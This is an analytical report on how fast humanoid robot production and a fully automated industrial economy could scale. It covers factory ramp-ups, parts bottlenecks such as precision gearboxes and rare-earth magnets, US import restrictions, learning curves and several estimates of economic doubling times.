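Figure has published the most about its ramp-up. When it introduced its BotQ factory in March 2025, it said the first line would be able to make up to 12,000 robots a year (The Robot Report, *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility*, 2025). Koetsier estimates in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month* that the company shipped about 150 robots in 2025, then 60 in February 2026 and 120 in March.

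Figure has since said that it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At one an hour, day and night, it would make 8,760 a year. But Figure says only that it has "demonstrated" this cycle time, and it had built just over 350 robots of the current model when it made the claim. Counterpoint Research counted fewer than 650 robots shipped in the first half of 2026. A factory making one an hour would build 650 in about 27 days. Shipments may understate production because Figure keeps many robots for its own research, but it probably ran at the hourly pace only briefly.

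Figure reports that its biggest problems were faulty output and slow assembly steps, which helps explain why reaching full output takes time. It had to check hundreds of suppliers, because one bad part can spoil a finished robot. Just over 80% of its robots now pass their final tests on the first attempt.

1X has filled its first year's capacity with orders but hasn't said how many robots it has made. When the factory opened in April 2026, it had produced 17,000 motors. 1X says its motors drive each of the 22 movements in NEO's hand. If each movement has its own motor and the 17,000 includes hand motors, that would be enough for fewer than 400 robots. The early robots went to 1X's own staff for testing. The Los Angeles Times reports that 1X plans to make 100,000 robots by the end of 2027, while 1X says it will be producing at a rate of 100,000 a year by then. A factory could reach that rate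 in December 2027 having made far fewer than 100,000 robots.

The same distinction matters much more at Tesla. Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) quotes Musk as saying it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million robots a year at Fremont. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives his target as 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, about 50 times AgiBot's recent rate. If weekly output rose in a straight line from zero in late October 2026 to that target, Tesla would make about 620,000 robots by the end of 2027. If output started at 20 a week and grew by a constant percentage to the same final rate, the total would be about 180,000.

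Musk himself expects the slower start. In an earnings call transcribed by AllMind AI, he said that production is harder to ramp up when more of the parts are new. Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its electric cars from existing suppliers, but for Optimus it had to build a supply chain or make the parts itself. The design isn't final either. Teslarati reports that Tesla expects to spend until the end of 2027 improving the robot's AI, mechanics, reliability and service life, and hopes to reach full output and start deliveries to outside companies at that point. Until then, the main planned use for the robots is a training programme with 10,000 to 20,000 of them, which Tesla could make in a week at the full rate. Tesla therefore has good reason not to make hundreds of thousands of robots in 2027, even if it can.

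XPeng has slightly delayed mass production of its IRON robot. In September it planned to start by the end of 2026, but Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) gives the new date as January 2027. The company says more than 80% of the production line's core processes are automated. IRON will first work as a guide in shops and on tours, and XPeng's chief executive admits that the robot's hands are at an early stage. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics are further behind, as their Atlas robot is not due to start work until 2028.

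So far, companies have set up robot lines within months but then produced far less than the stated capacity. Manufacturing difficulties explain some of the gap. Weak demand for robots that can't yet do much probably explains some too, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. A sudden leap in what robots can do would remove the demand problem, so industries that faced urgent demand in the past may be a better guide to what would follow.

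### How fast industries have grown in emergencies

Epoch AI compares output growth before and after several demand shocks, sudden rises in demand that made producers expand as fast as they could. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column converts the post-shock multiplier into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
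|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

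In the cases Epoch AI considers most comparable, the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes the extremes, drones at 1.2 and rubber at more than 4. Output of robot arms has been growing by about 9% a year, a multiplier of 1.09. A shock of that size would raise the multiplier to between 1.5 and 2.4, so output would double every 10 to 20 months. Epoch AI gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot in general and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots.

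This is good evidence for part of the rapid-buildout view. Human managers in the 1940s doubled the output of complicated machines in less than a year and kept it growing fast for several years. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might be worth far more to their makers than tanks were to a wartime government, so companies would have more money to spend on removing obstacles. Drone makers in Ukraine started in small workshops without waiting for factories, and production grew to more than 2 million a year. The worldwide multiplier is low despite this growth, presumably because other countries were already making many similar drones.

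But the fastest growth came when governments could make whole industries change what they produced. American and European shell makers had urgent orders, but their governments had less control over the economy, and shell output took about twice as long to double as American fighter production. A private robot maker's situation would be more like that of the shell makers, unless a government took charge as in *AI 2027*.

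Starting points also distort the multipliers. American tank output was already more than doubling each year before the shock, perhaps because rearmament had begun. Synthetic rubber has the highest multiplier in the table because it started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with enormous government funding. The recent growth in humanoid robot output also started from almost nothing.

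Robot designs may be less settled than the wartime products were. A factory can copy a tank that works in battle, but a robot maker that expands before its robots' hands and joints are reliable may have to rebuild its production lines or repair hundreds of thousands of machines. Tesla's plan to expand production while it improves the design carries this risk.

The most important difference is that the wartime economies got much of their growth by diverting resources. Car plants made tanks and planes instead of cars. Converting existing plants to make robots could also raise output very quickly at first, but only until the suitable plants have switched. After that, the industry has to expand its buildings, machines and suppliers, and the wartime figures for single products don't show that all of those can double every year. The precedents therefore support the early robot boom in *AI 2027*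 better than they support an economy that keeps doubling yearly afterwards.

### Why a chip plant takes longer

Some plants take much longer, such as the chip factory Tesla is building in Austin, Texas. In October 2026, when it announced the first robots from Fremont, Tesla said construction in Austin was continuing and that it planned to start commissioning the equipment in 2027, ETV Bharat reports. Commissioning means installing machines and proving that they work, so the first saleable chips will come later still. Musk's target for Fremont in 2027 is 20,000 robots a week.

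A robot plant mostly assembles parts, and workers can fix a badly fitted arm. Chip makers build nanometre-scale patterns in clean rooms, and a small error early in the process can ruin a chip beyond repair. Epoch AI uses this contrast to explain why even precision gearboxes should be easier to scale up than chips, since gearboxes have tolerances in micrometres and need no clean room. Better planning could speed up the design of a chip plant and help engineers find faults, but the plant would still need specialised machines from a few suppliers, and engineers would still have to test every process change on real wafers.

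Robot makers can buy chips from existing plants, so slow construction of new chip plants need not delay the first few million robots. It matters more for Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which would need its own new chip plants. If each plant took several years to build and reach full output, the AI's supply of new computers would grow much more slowly than its supply of robots.

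## Components, materials and the price of a robot

A finished robot plant can assemble robots only as fast as parts arrive. Most of a humanoid's parts resemble ones that suppliers already make in enormous numbers for cars, phones or machine tools. A few parts, mainly precision gearboxes, come from much smaller industries that would have to grow many times over before anyone could build ten million humanoids a year.

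### What is inside a humanoid

Actuators, the units that move the joints, are the most expensive parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts them at 40 to 60% of the total cost of parts. Sensors account for 10 to 20%, computers and control electronics for 10 to 15%, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10% each. The parts for one robot typically cost $30,000 to $150,000, and the usual long-term target is under $20,000.

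In most joints, the actuator is an electric motor attached to a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns the motor's speed into torque, or turning force:

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

A motor that produces 2 newton-metres of torque, connected to a 50:1 reducer with 90% efficiency, turns the joint with 90 newton-metres at a fiftieth of the motor's speed. Patsnap, a patent-data company, describes a humanoid design that needs 204 to 307 newton-metres at the hips and knees but only 15 to 22 at the wrists and head. The gears also have to fit together closely. If a shoulder has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can be off by 1.2 millimetres, which is too much for a lot of assembly work.

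Knees and ankles carry heavy loads over a short range of movement, so some designs use a roller screw instead, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report*. The motor turns the screw, which pushes the limb in a straight line. In either kind of joint, an encoder measures the position and a torque or force sensor measures the load. The computer compares these readings with the planned movement and corrects the motors, often about a thousand times a second. Hands need smaller versions of these parts. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands.

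### How many robots today's parts could supply

Epoch AI estimates the world's yearly output of each part and divides it by the number of those parts in one robot. The part with the lowest result sets the ceiling on robot production:

ceiling = the smallest value of (yearly output of a part ÷ number per robot)

Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. Epoch AI's typical humanoid has six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Manufacturers also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which at four per robot is enough for the same number.

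| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gear down the motors in load-bearing joints, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gear down the motors in joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | Do the same where space is tight, as in wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure the position of each joint | 1,250,000 |
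| Torque sensors | Measure the load on a joint | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a strong, straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | Direct the motors | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries are not close to limiting robot production. Battery makers produce about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of capacity a year. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, ten million of them would use 1% of that.

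The ceiling of 500,000 overstates what robot makers could get today, because it assumes that they buy every suitable reducer in the world. If other industries kept 80% of the supply, the ceiling would fall to 100,000. Humanoid makers probably don't face that limit yet. Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000 humanoids in 2026. Those would need 12% of the world's planetary and cycloidal reducers if they all matched Epoch AI's typical robot, and many are smaller. Epoch AI projects that production will reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 on current trends. That would take 40% of today's reducer output, so robot makers would be competing seriously with other buyers unless suppliers had expanded by then.

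Engineers could also design around the scarcest type of reducer, but this wouldn't raise the ceiling much. The table implies that each robot uses 22 reducers, 12 of them strain-wave. The world makes about 17 million reducers of all three types a year, enough for only about 770,000 humanoids even if the types were perfectly interchangeable.

These figures are rough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers demand for robot parts nearly impossible to estimate, because there is no standard list of parts and the supply data are poor. Epoch AI thinks its output estimates for motors, screws, sensors and encoders are probably too low.

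### How fast suppliers could expand

The ceiling also understates future supply, because reducer makers can build more capacity. Epoch AI considers it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with suppliers' current plans. It expects this growth to support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. It thinks output could plausibly rise 10 to 30 times after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

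McKinsey is more worried about strain-wave reducers and roller screws. It says that strain-wave reducers are hard to scale because they need special tools, precise measuring equipment and long qualification tests, and that roller screws are at even greater risk of shortage. Yet in Epoch AI's table, both are more plentiful than planetary and cycloidal reducers. The assessments differ mostly because Epoch AI compares current output with what robots need, while McKinsey considers how hard it would be to increase output.

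Robot parts are expensive partly because demand is low. According to McKinsey, suppliers won't invest in high-volume production lines until robot makers order more parts, but robots stay too expensive to sell in large numbers until the parts get cheaper. If robots suddenly became much more capable, orders would rise and suppliers would invest, but they would still need time to install and test their machines.

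Chinese suppliers have been expanding. GearKo says it has raised its yearly capacity for planetary and strain-wave reducers from 400,000 to 1 million. At 18 per humanoid, the extra 600,000 would supply about 33,000 robots a year. The newsletter thebodyproblem reports that Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's strain-wave market since 2018, though that reflects customers won from rivals as well as higher output. According to Humanoid.guide (2026), Japan's Nabtesco still has 65% of the market for one major type of cycloidal reducer, and Harmonic Drive Systems has half the market for strain-wave reducers.

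Reducers are an obstacle to the fastest forecasts, but probably not for decades. If the million robots a month in *AI 2027* were all humanoids of Epoch AI's typical design, they would need 72 million planetary reducers a year by the end of 2028, or 24 times current output. Epoch AI considers growth on that scale plausible only by 2030. It thinks that if a demand shock came at the end of 2027, humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These estimates assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, but a very capable AI might find designs with fewer gears.

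### Why better hands would make parts scarcer

Epoch AI's typical humanoid is a fairly cheap model without very dexterous hands. If much of the industry copied Optimus's hands, Epoch AI thinks each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. (Epoch AI counts about 50 actuators per hand, whereas McKinsey's 50 seems to cover both hands.) Tripling the total from 22 to 66 would add 44 reducers. If these were all strain-wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of that type, and current supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year. The number could be lower still, because finger joints need much smaller gears, which existing factories may not be able to make in sufficient quantity.

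Epoch AI doubts that this will slow the first wave of robots much, since warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full human dexterity and good software can sometimes make up for simple grippers. But dexterous hands would help most with the physical work furthest from automation, such as repairing machines and connecting cables in tight spaces. An industry that maintained itself without people might therefore need many of the robots that are hardest to supply.

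### Magnets and trade restrictions

Some shortages come from government decisions. Compact, powerful motors need permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals. McKinsey reports that China controls about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the processing and refining for magnets. Recent changes to China's export licences have made supplies less predictable, and Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus. Chinese robot makers don't face the same risk, so the obstacle is much greater for an American buildout than for a Chinese one.

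The United States, for its part, has restricted robot imports. On 28 July 2026, its communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment that it considers a security risk. New models of listed equipment generally can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

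The rule applies to robots from every foreign country, although news reports described it as a ban on Chinese robots. Companies can still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, owners can keep using their robots, and federal agencies can buy any robot. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule covers mobile ground robots above 4.4 pounds that have sensors and a data connection. That includes humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse vehicles and larger household robots. Fixed industrial robots, which do most factory automation today, are exempt.

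The definition of "foreign-produced" could affect American companies too. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. Makers can still import motors and gearboxes, but doing so lowers the domestic share. On McKinsey's figures, a robot with entirely foreign actuators would be at most 60% domestic, so it wouldn't qualify even if its assembly and all its other parts were American.

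Companies can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) says officials were expected to exempt many suppliers from outside China. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) says the products approved by late October included a robotic floor cleaner, warehouse vehicles and a South Korean company's whole range of automated vehicles, but it lists no approvals for major Chinese humanoid makers.

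Makers can update the software of robot models that were already authorised, but they need special permission to change the hardware. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC first gave a robot maker that permission in early November. Companies are still redesigning their robots' hands and joints, so a robot whose hardware can't change may soon be out of date.

The US import ban probably has little immediate effect on industrial production. The United States was the largest foreign market for Chinese humanoids in 2025 (Liu, 2026, *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*), but Americans used them almost entirely for entertainment and research, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots*. A Morningstar analyst told Chan (2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*) that the restriction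 would not materially slow China's development of humanoids, because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets.

These restrictions may have a larger effect later, if American manufacturers want millions of robots and have to build a parts industry that China already has. Governments can lift the restrictions much faster than a supplier can build a gear factory, and *AI 2027* assumes in its account of special economic zones that they would want to. But it also describes an arms race between the United States and China, which would give each country a strong reason to keep parts from the other.

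### What a learning curve predicts

Manufactured goods often get cheaper as companies gain experience making them. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning all the units ever made:

C(n) = C₀ × (n / n₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative output is n₀, C(n) is the unit cost when cumulative output is n, and r is the learning rate, the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles.

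Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to make once makers have built 20,000, and the learning rate is 20%, meaning the cost falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles. By 640,000 robots, output has doubled five times, so the cost is $50,000 × 0.8⁵, or about $16,400. With a learning rate of 10%, it is about $29,500.

How many years this takes depends on how fast output grows. If yearly output doubles every year, cumulative output roughly doubles too, so five doublings take about five years. If output grows by 8% a year, as the IFR forecasts for industrial robots, five doublings take about 45 years. Faster growth makes robots cheaper sooner, which can attract more buyers and keep growth fast. A cheaper robot is also easier for an automated industry to copy. In the hardware-paced view, this process is slow because few buyers want robots that are still expensive and unreliable.

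Applying a single learning curve to the whole robot may also be too optimistic. Car and electronics companies already make so many motors, batteries and cameras that a few hundred thousand robots would barely add to the total. If half of the $50,000 went on parts like these and their cost stayed the same, five doublings of production at a 20% learning rate for the other half would reduce the total only to about $33,200. The largest savings would have to come from reducers, hands, force sensors and assembly.

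Morgan Stanley's forecast is surprisingly cautious by this measure. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that the bank expects the cost of a humanoid to fall from about $200,000 today to $50,000 by 2050, when there would be a billion robots. Going from some 20,000 robots to a billion takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so the forecast implies a learning rate of only about 9%. Hindustan Times reports that Smart Analytics Global expects industry revenue of about $1.6 billion in 2026, or roughly $27,000 for each humanoid shipped, which is already below the bank's figure for 2050. The bank is presumably pricing a much more capable machine than the average humanoid on sale today.

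### Why humanoids have become cheaper

Advertised robot prices have fallen sharply. Unitree's mid-size G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and its smaller R1 Air at 29,900 yuan, according to an English translation of the company's prospectus by saranormous (2026). PrimeBOT's robots are cheaper, at 19,999 yuan, but they are different machines, so their price isn't evidence that a G1 could be made for that amount.

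Unitree's average prices have the same problem, because they fall whenever customers choose more of the small models, even if no model gets cheaper. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that Unitree cut the average price of its humanoids to 167,600 yuan in the first nine months of 2025 to win more of the market. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that for the whole year it earned 868 million yuan from humanoids and shipped more than 5,500, which works out to about 158,000 yuan each.

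Unitree's prices are low even though it earns a high gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. That margin rose from 44% in 2022 to about 60% in 2025. If humanoids earn the same margin as its other products, the average one costs about 63,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) to make, less than a third of the lowest parts cost in McKinsey's range. Unitree attributes its low costs to making major parts itself, including motors and reducers, and to bulk discounts from suppliers. Its robots are also mostly smaller than the ones car makers are testing. Between 2022 and 2025 Unitree moved from selling mainly four-legged robots to selling mainly humanoids, which makes the rising margin weaker evidence that its manufacturing got cheaper.

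A margin that high also means Unitree could halve its average price and still cover its production costs. If a rival forced it to, the price would fall by half without any improvement in manufacturing.

Other Chinese makers have much less room to cut prices. Unitree's prospectus shows that UBTECH lost about 1.09 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 1.31 billion. Investors were therefore covering some of its costs, but the loss doesn't prove that UBTECH sold humanoids below cost, because it includes research and most of the company's business was in other products. Governments may be covering some costs too. According to McKinsey, China has committed $138 billion to a state-backed venture fund for AI, robotics and other technologies, but it is unclear how much of that money lowers the price of a robot. Epoch AI says that Chinese reducer makers accept lower margins than their competitors, so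 parts can get cheaper without becoming easier to make.

Some savings do come from better design. The design Patsnap describes has 42 actuators but only seven basic types, so the maker can share tools and buy parts in bulk. It also drops the motor that bends the trunk and uses the hips for that movement. These savings could last because they don't depend on suppliers selling at a loss.

A fair comparison would track the price and production cost of robots with the same strength, hands and working life from year to year. Even then, the cost per useful hour would depend heavily on speed and reliability. Metaculus' forecasting question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000. Its 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. Many robots already cost less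 than $20,000, so most of the remaining doubt is presumably about what a robot at that price could learn to do.

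## Robots and automated factories that build more robots

People still do much of the work of making robots and of running the mines, steel mills and power stations that robot production depends on. If robots could do all of that work, each batch of new robots could staff more mines and factories, which would make more robots. This is the feedback loop behind an industrial explosion. The loop's speed depends on how long the machines take to make a second set of everything they need, including buildings and power supplies. Three calculations put that time at roughly a year, all on the assumption that machines can already do every job.

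### From directed workers to self-copying factories

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones or other sensors so that it can watch them and suggest improvements. Robots then gradually replace the workers until factories can reproduce themselves without people. A group of factories could do this together by making parts for each other's machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things atom by atom, and their size lets them multiply faster.

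The stage with human workers needs no robots, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at planning. It is also how the special economic zones in *AI 2027* get much of their early work done. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold by multiplying three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The evidence for these numbers is uneven. Studies of workers within the same firm suggest that the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. For differences between firms, Davidson and Hadshar use research suggesting that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They give no source for the doubling of the manual workforce, which would come from office workers displaced by AI. They also cite no factory where instructions from an AI produced gains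 this large.

The third part of Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to doubt the threefold gain from better-run firms. It reports that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI might fix, such as management and computing. The rest comes from location, pricing and errors in the data. If AI closed a third of that gap, the average plant's output would rise by about 17%.

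Electricity is another problem, because ten times the output would take nearly ten times the power unless factories became far more efficient. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses figures showing that American utilities already run at 73% of capacity, with plants operating about 140 of the 168 hours in a week. So existing power stations couldn't even double their output, and new ones take years to build.

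Extra workers would help more where equipment often stands idle. Construction sites operate for about 40 hours a week and mines for about 46, so night and weekend shifts could in principle multiply the work the same excavators do. AI direction could plausibly double or triple output in industries like these. The evidence doesn't support a tenfold gain across the physical economy unless it also builds a lot of new equipment.

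### Estimating the speed from the value of factories

A simple way to estimate how fast automated industry could grow is to compare the value of its equipment with the value of what the equipment makes in a year. Davidson and Hadshar use figures for American manufacturing in 2022. They measure production by value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the value of what it bought from other industries. They give value added as $2.6 billion and physical capital as $5.4 billion, but they must mean trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* series puts manufacturing value added at $2.67 trillion that year. Its *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts all private nonresidential capital at $33.7 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is a plausible share for manufacturing.

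Their summary table also prints the formula upside down, with value added divided by capital. The correct version is:

doubling time = capital ÷ yearly value added = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This treats the new factories as if they stood unused until the whole second set was complete. If each new machine starts work immediately and industry reinvests everything it makes, growth compounds. The growth rate is g = 2.6 ÷ 5.4 = 0.48 per year, and the doubling time is shorter:

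doubling time = ln 2 ÷ g = 0.693 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years

But some of the output has to replace machines that wear out. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, g falls to 0.40 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar also adjust for labour costs and for how factories would be run. Human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and robots would do that work for less, though not for free. But automated factories could run day and night, and they suggest that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, which are guesses and affect the result as much as the data do, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

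The calculation also treats manufacturing as if it could grow alone. Factories buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, which have expensive equipment of their own. If manufacturing doubled every year and power generation didn't, there would soon be too little electricity to run the new factories.

### Estimating the speed from a robot's earnings

Davidson and Hadshar's other method asks how long a robot takes to earn the cost of building another robot. They imagine a humanoid that can do any manual job. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for a replacement in:

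100,000 ÷ 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

They expect the robot population to take longer than five months to double, partly because nobody could build the extra factories in time. Doubling that fast would require new factories within weeks, and factories normally take one to two years to build.

The other is that the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in T years, the robots made in those T years have to cover the whole cost, so the factory's share of each robot's cost rises by a factor of 10/T. Suppose a fraction f of the $100,000 normally pays for the factory. In thousands of dollars, the robots break even when:

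240 × T = 100 × (1 − f) + 100 × f × (10 ÷ T)

| Share of the robot's price that pays for the factory | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 30% | 15 months |
| All of it | 24 months |

These corrections lead Davidson and Hadshar to a doubling time of one to two years. They then reduce it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the one based on capital. They write in the main text that doubling would take on the order of a year, but they end the appendix with "on the order of a few years".

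A more basic weakness is the assumption that a robot's work is worth $240,000, which holds only while labour is scarce and the robot has equipment to use. The ten-millionth robot would earn far less if nobody had built the lathes, excavators and furnaces for it to operate. Binder assumes an even better return, with a $30,000 robot that pays for itself in six weeks, yet he still concludes that the economy would take about a year to double, most of it spent making things other than robots.

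### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's method includes all of that other equipment. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Other government data show how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. At that rate, every industry grows in step, and the outputs satisfy:

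x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new equipment and buildings needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of outputs, all above zero, balances the equation.

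An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. One industry makes machines, including robots, and the other makes materials and energy.

- Each dollar of machines uses up $0.50 of materials.
- The machine industry needs $0.50 of machines in place for each dollar of yearly output.
- The materials industry needs $1.50 of machines for each dollar of yearly output.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

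Suppose the economy makes $100 billion of machines a year from $50 billion of materials. The machine industry needs $50 billion of equipment and the materials industry needs $75 billion, for a total of $125 billion. Replacing worn-out machines takes $12.5 billion of the year's output and leaves $87.5 billion for expansion. The growth rate is therefore 87.5 ÷ 125 = 0.70 per year, and the economy doubles in about a year.

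If materials were free, the machine industry could grow at a rate of 1.9 per year and double in less than five months. Growth is slower when materials must be produced, because this ties up capital in mines and power plants. The robot's earnings were a misleading guide for the same reason.

With the real tables, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the following doubling times, converted here from growth rates. Each row adds a cost to the one above it. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance.

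| What the model includes | Today's working hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder's main estimate is a doubling time of about one year, or well under two years with construction delays. Binder also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. An economy that doubles in ten months when it reinvests everything would take 20 months when it reinvests half, so this figure seems to leave out the delays. With delays, costlier resources and a similar amount of consumption, the table gives a doubling time of 2.2 years at emergency hours.

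Results for other industrial countries are similar. If labour is free, the average doubling time across 16 of them is 1.3 years, based on less detailed data, and Germany is the slowest at 1.8. Energy affects the doubling time more than the choice of country does. If the economy ran on solar power and batteries at projected 2030 costs, doubling at emergency hours would take about a year and a half, even before adding construction delays.

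The method suits the question of how fast AI could expand industry because it tracks physical production. Under this method, making robots would account for only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. In the United States today, construction accounts for 4.7% of output and machinery for 1.1%.

### Starting from today's economy

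An economy can't double every year until it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change. In the model, a planner keeps consumption at today's level and invests everything else to maximize long-run growth. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment.

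Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. With an investment rate of 30% and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

The size of the initial investment makes little difference. In a simpler version of the model, where investors put 13% of national output into a fully automated sector each year, that sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but an economy that doubles every year grows by a factor of 130 in about seven years.

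Robot numbers grow faster than energy output. If plants run around the clock and construction is never delayed, the model reaches about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. *AI 2027* projects considerably faster growth. Its zones are making a million robots a month about half a year after AI surpasses the best human experts, so they would produce 20 million in less than two years even if output stopped growing.

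The scenario reaches this speed by converting existing factories, but the model suggests that conversion would do little for the economy as a whole. Letting the planner take apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse brings the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Most of the useful equipment is already making things that people need, and much of the remaining capital is housing. Converting car plants could therefore produce a surge of robots without a similar surge in the power stations and mines that further growth would need.

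### Whether the doublings would get faster

These estimates keep technology fixed, but robots should get easier to make as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves from other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, which never exceeds six years however many doublings occur. Some physical limit must eventually stop this acceleration. As a guide to that limit, Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

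Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies prove that complicated physical things can multiply quickly, but not that mines and chip plants could. The article describes engineering studies of particular technologies as better evidence. The only public example it identifies with explicit assumptions about AI is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. This design is more informative than a comparison with animals, though a solar farm is much simpler than the industry that makes its panels and robots.

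Better production methods might also speed up growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an automated economy could double in four to eight months if it adapted its methods to cheap labour. Binder is most confident about savings such as eliminating offices, canteens and payroll departments, which an unstaffed factory doesn't need. These savings shorten the doubling time from about 12 months to between nine and ten. Older methods could also help if robot labour were nearly free. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than one from 2017 but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. The potential growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with expensive equipment.

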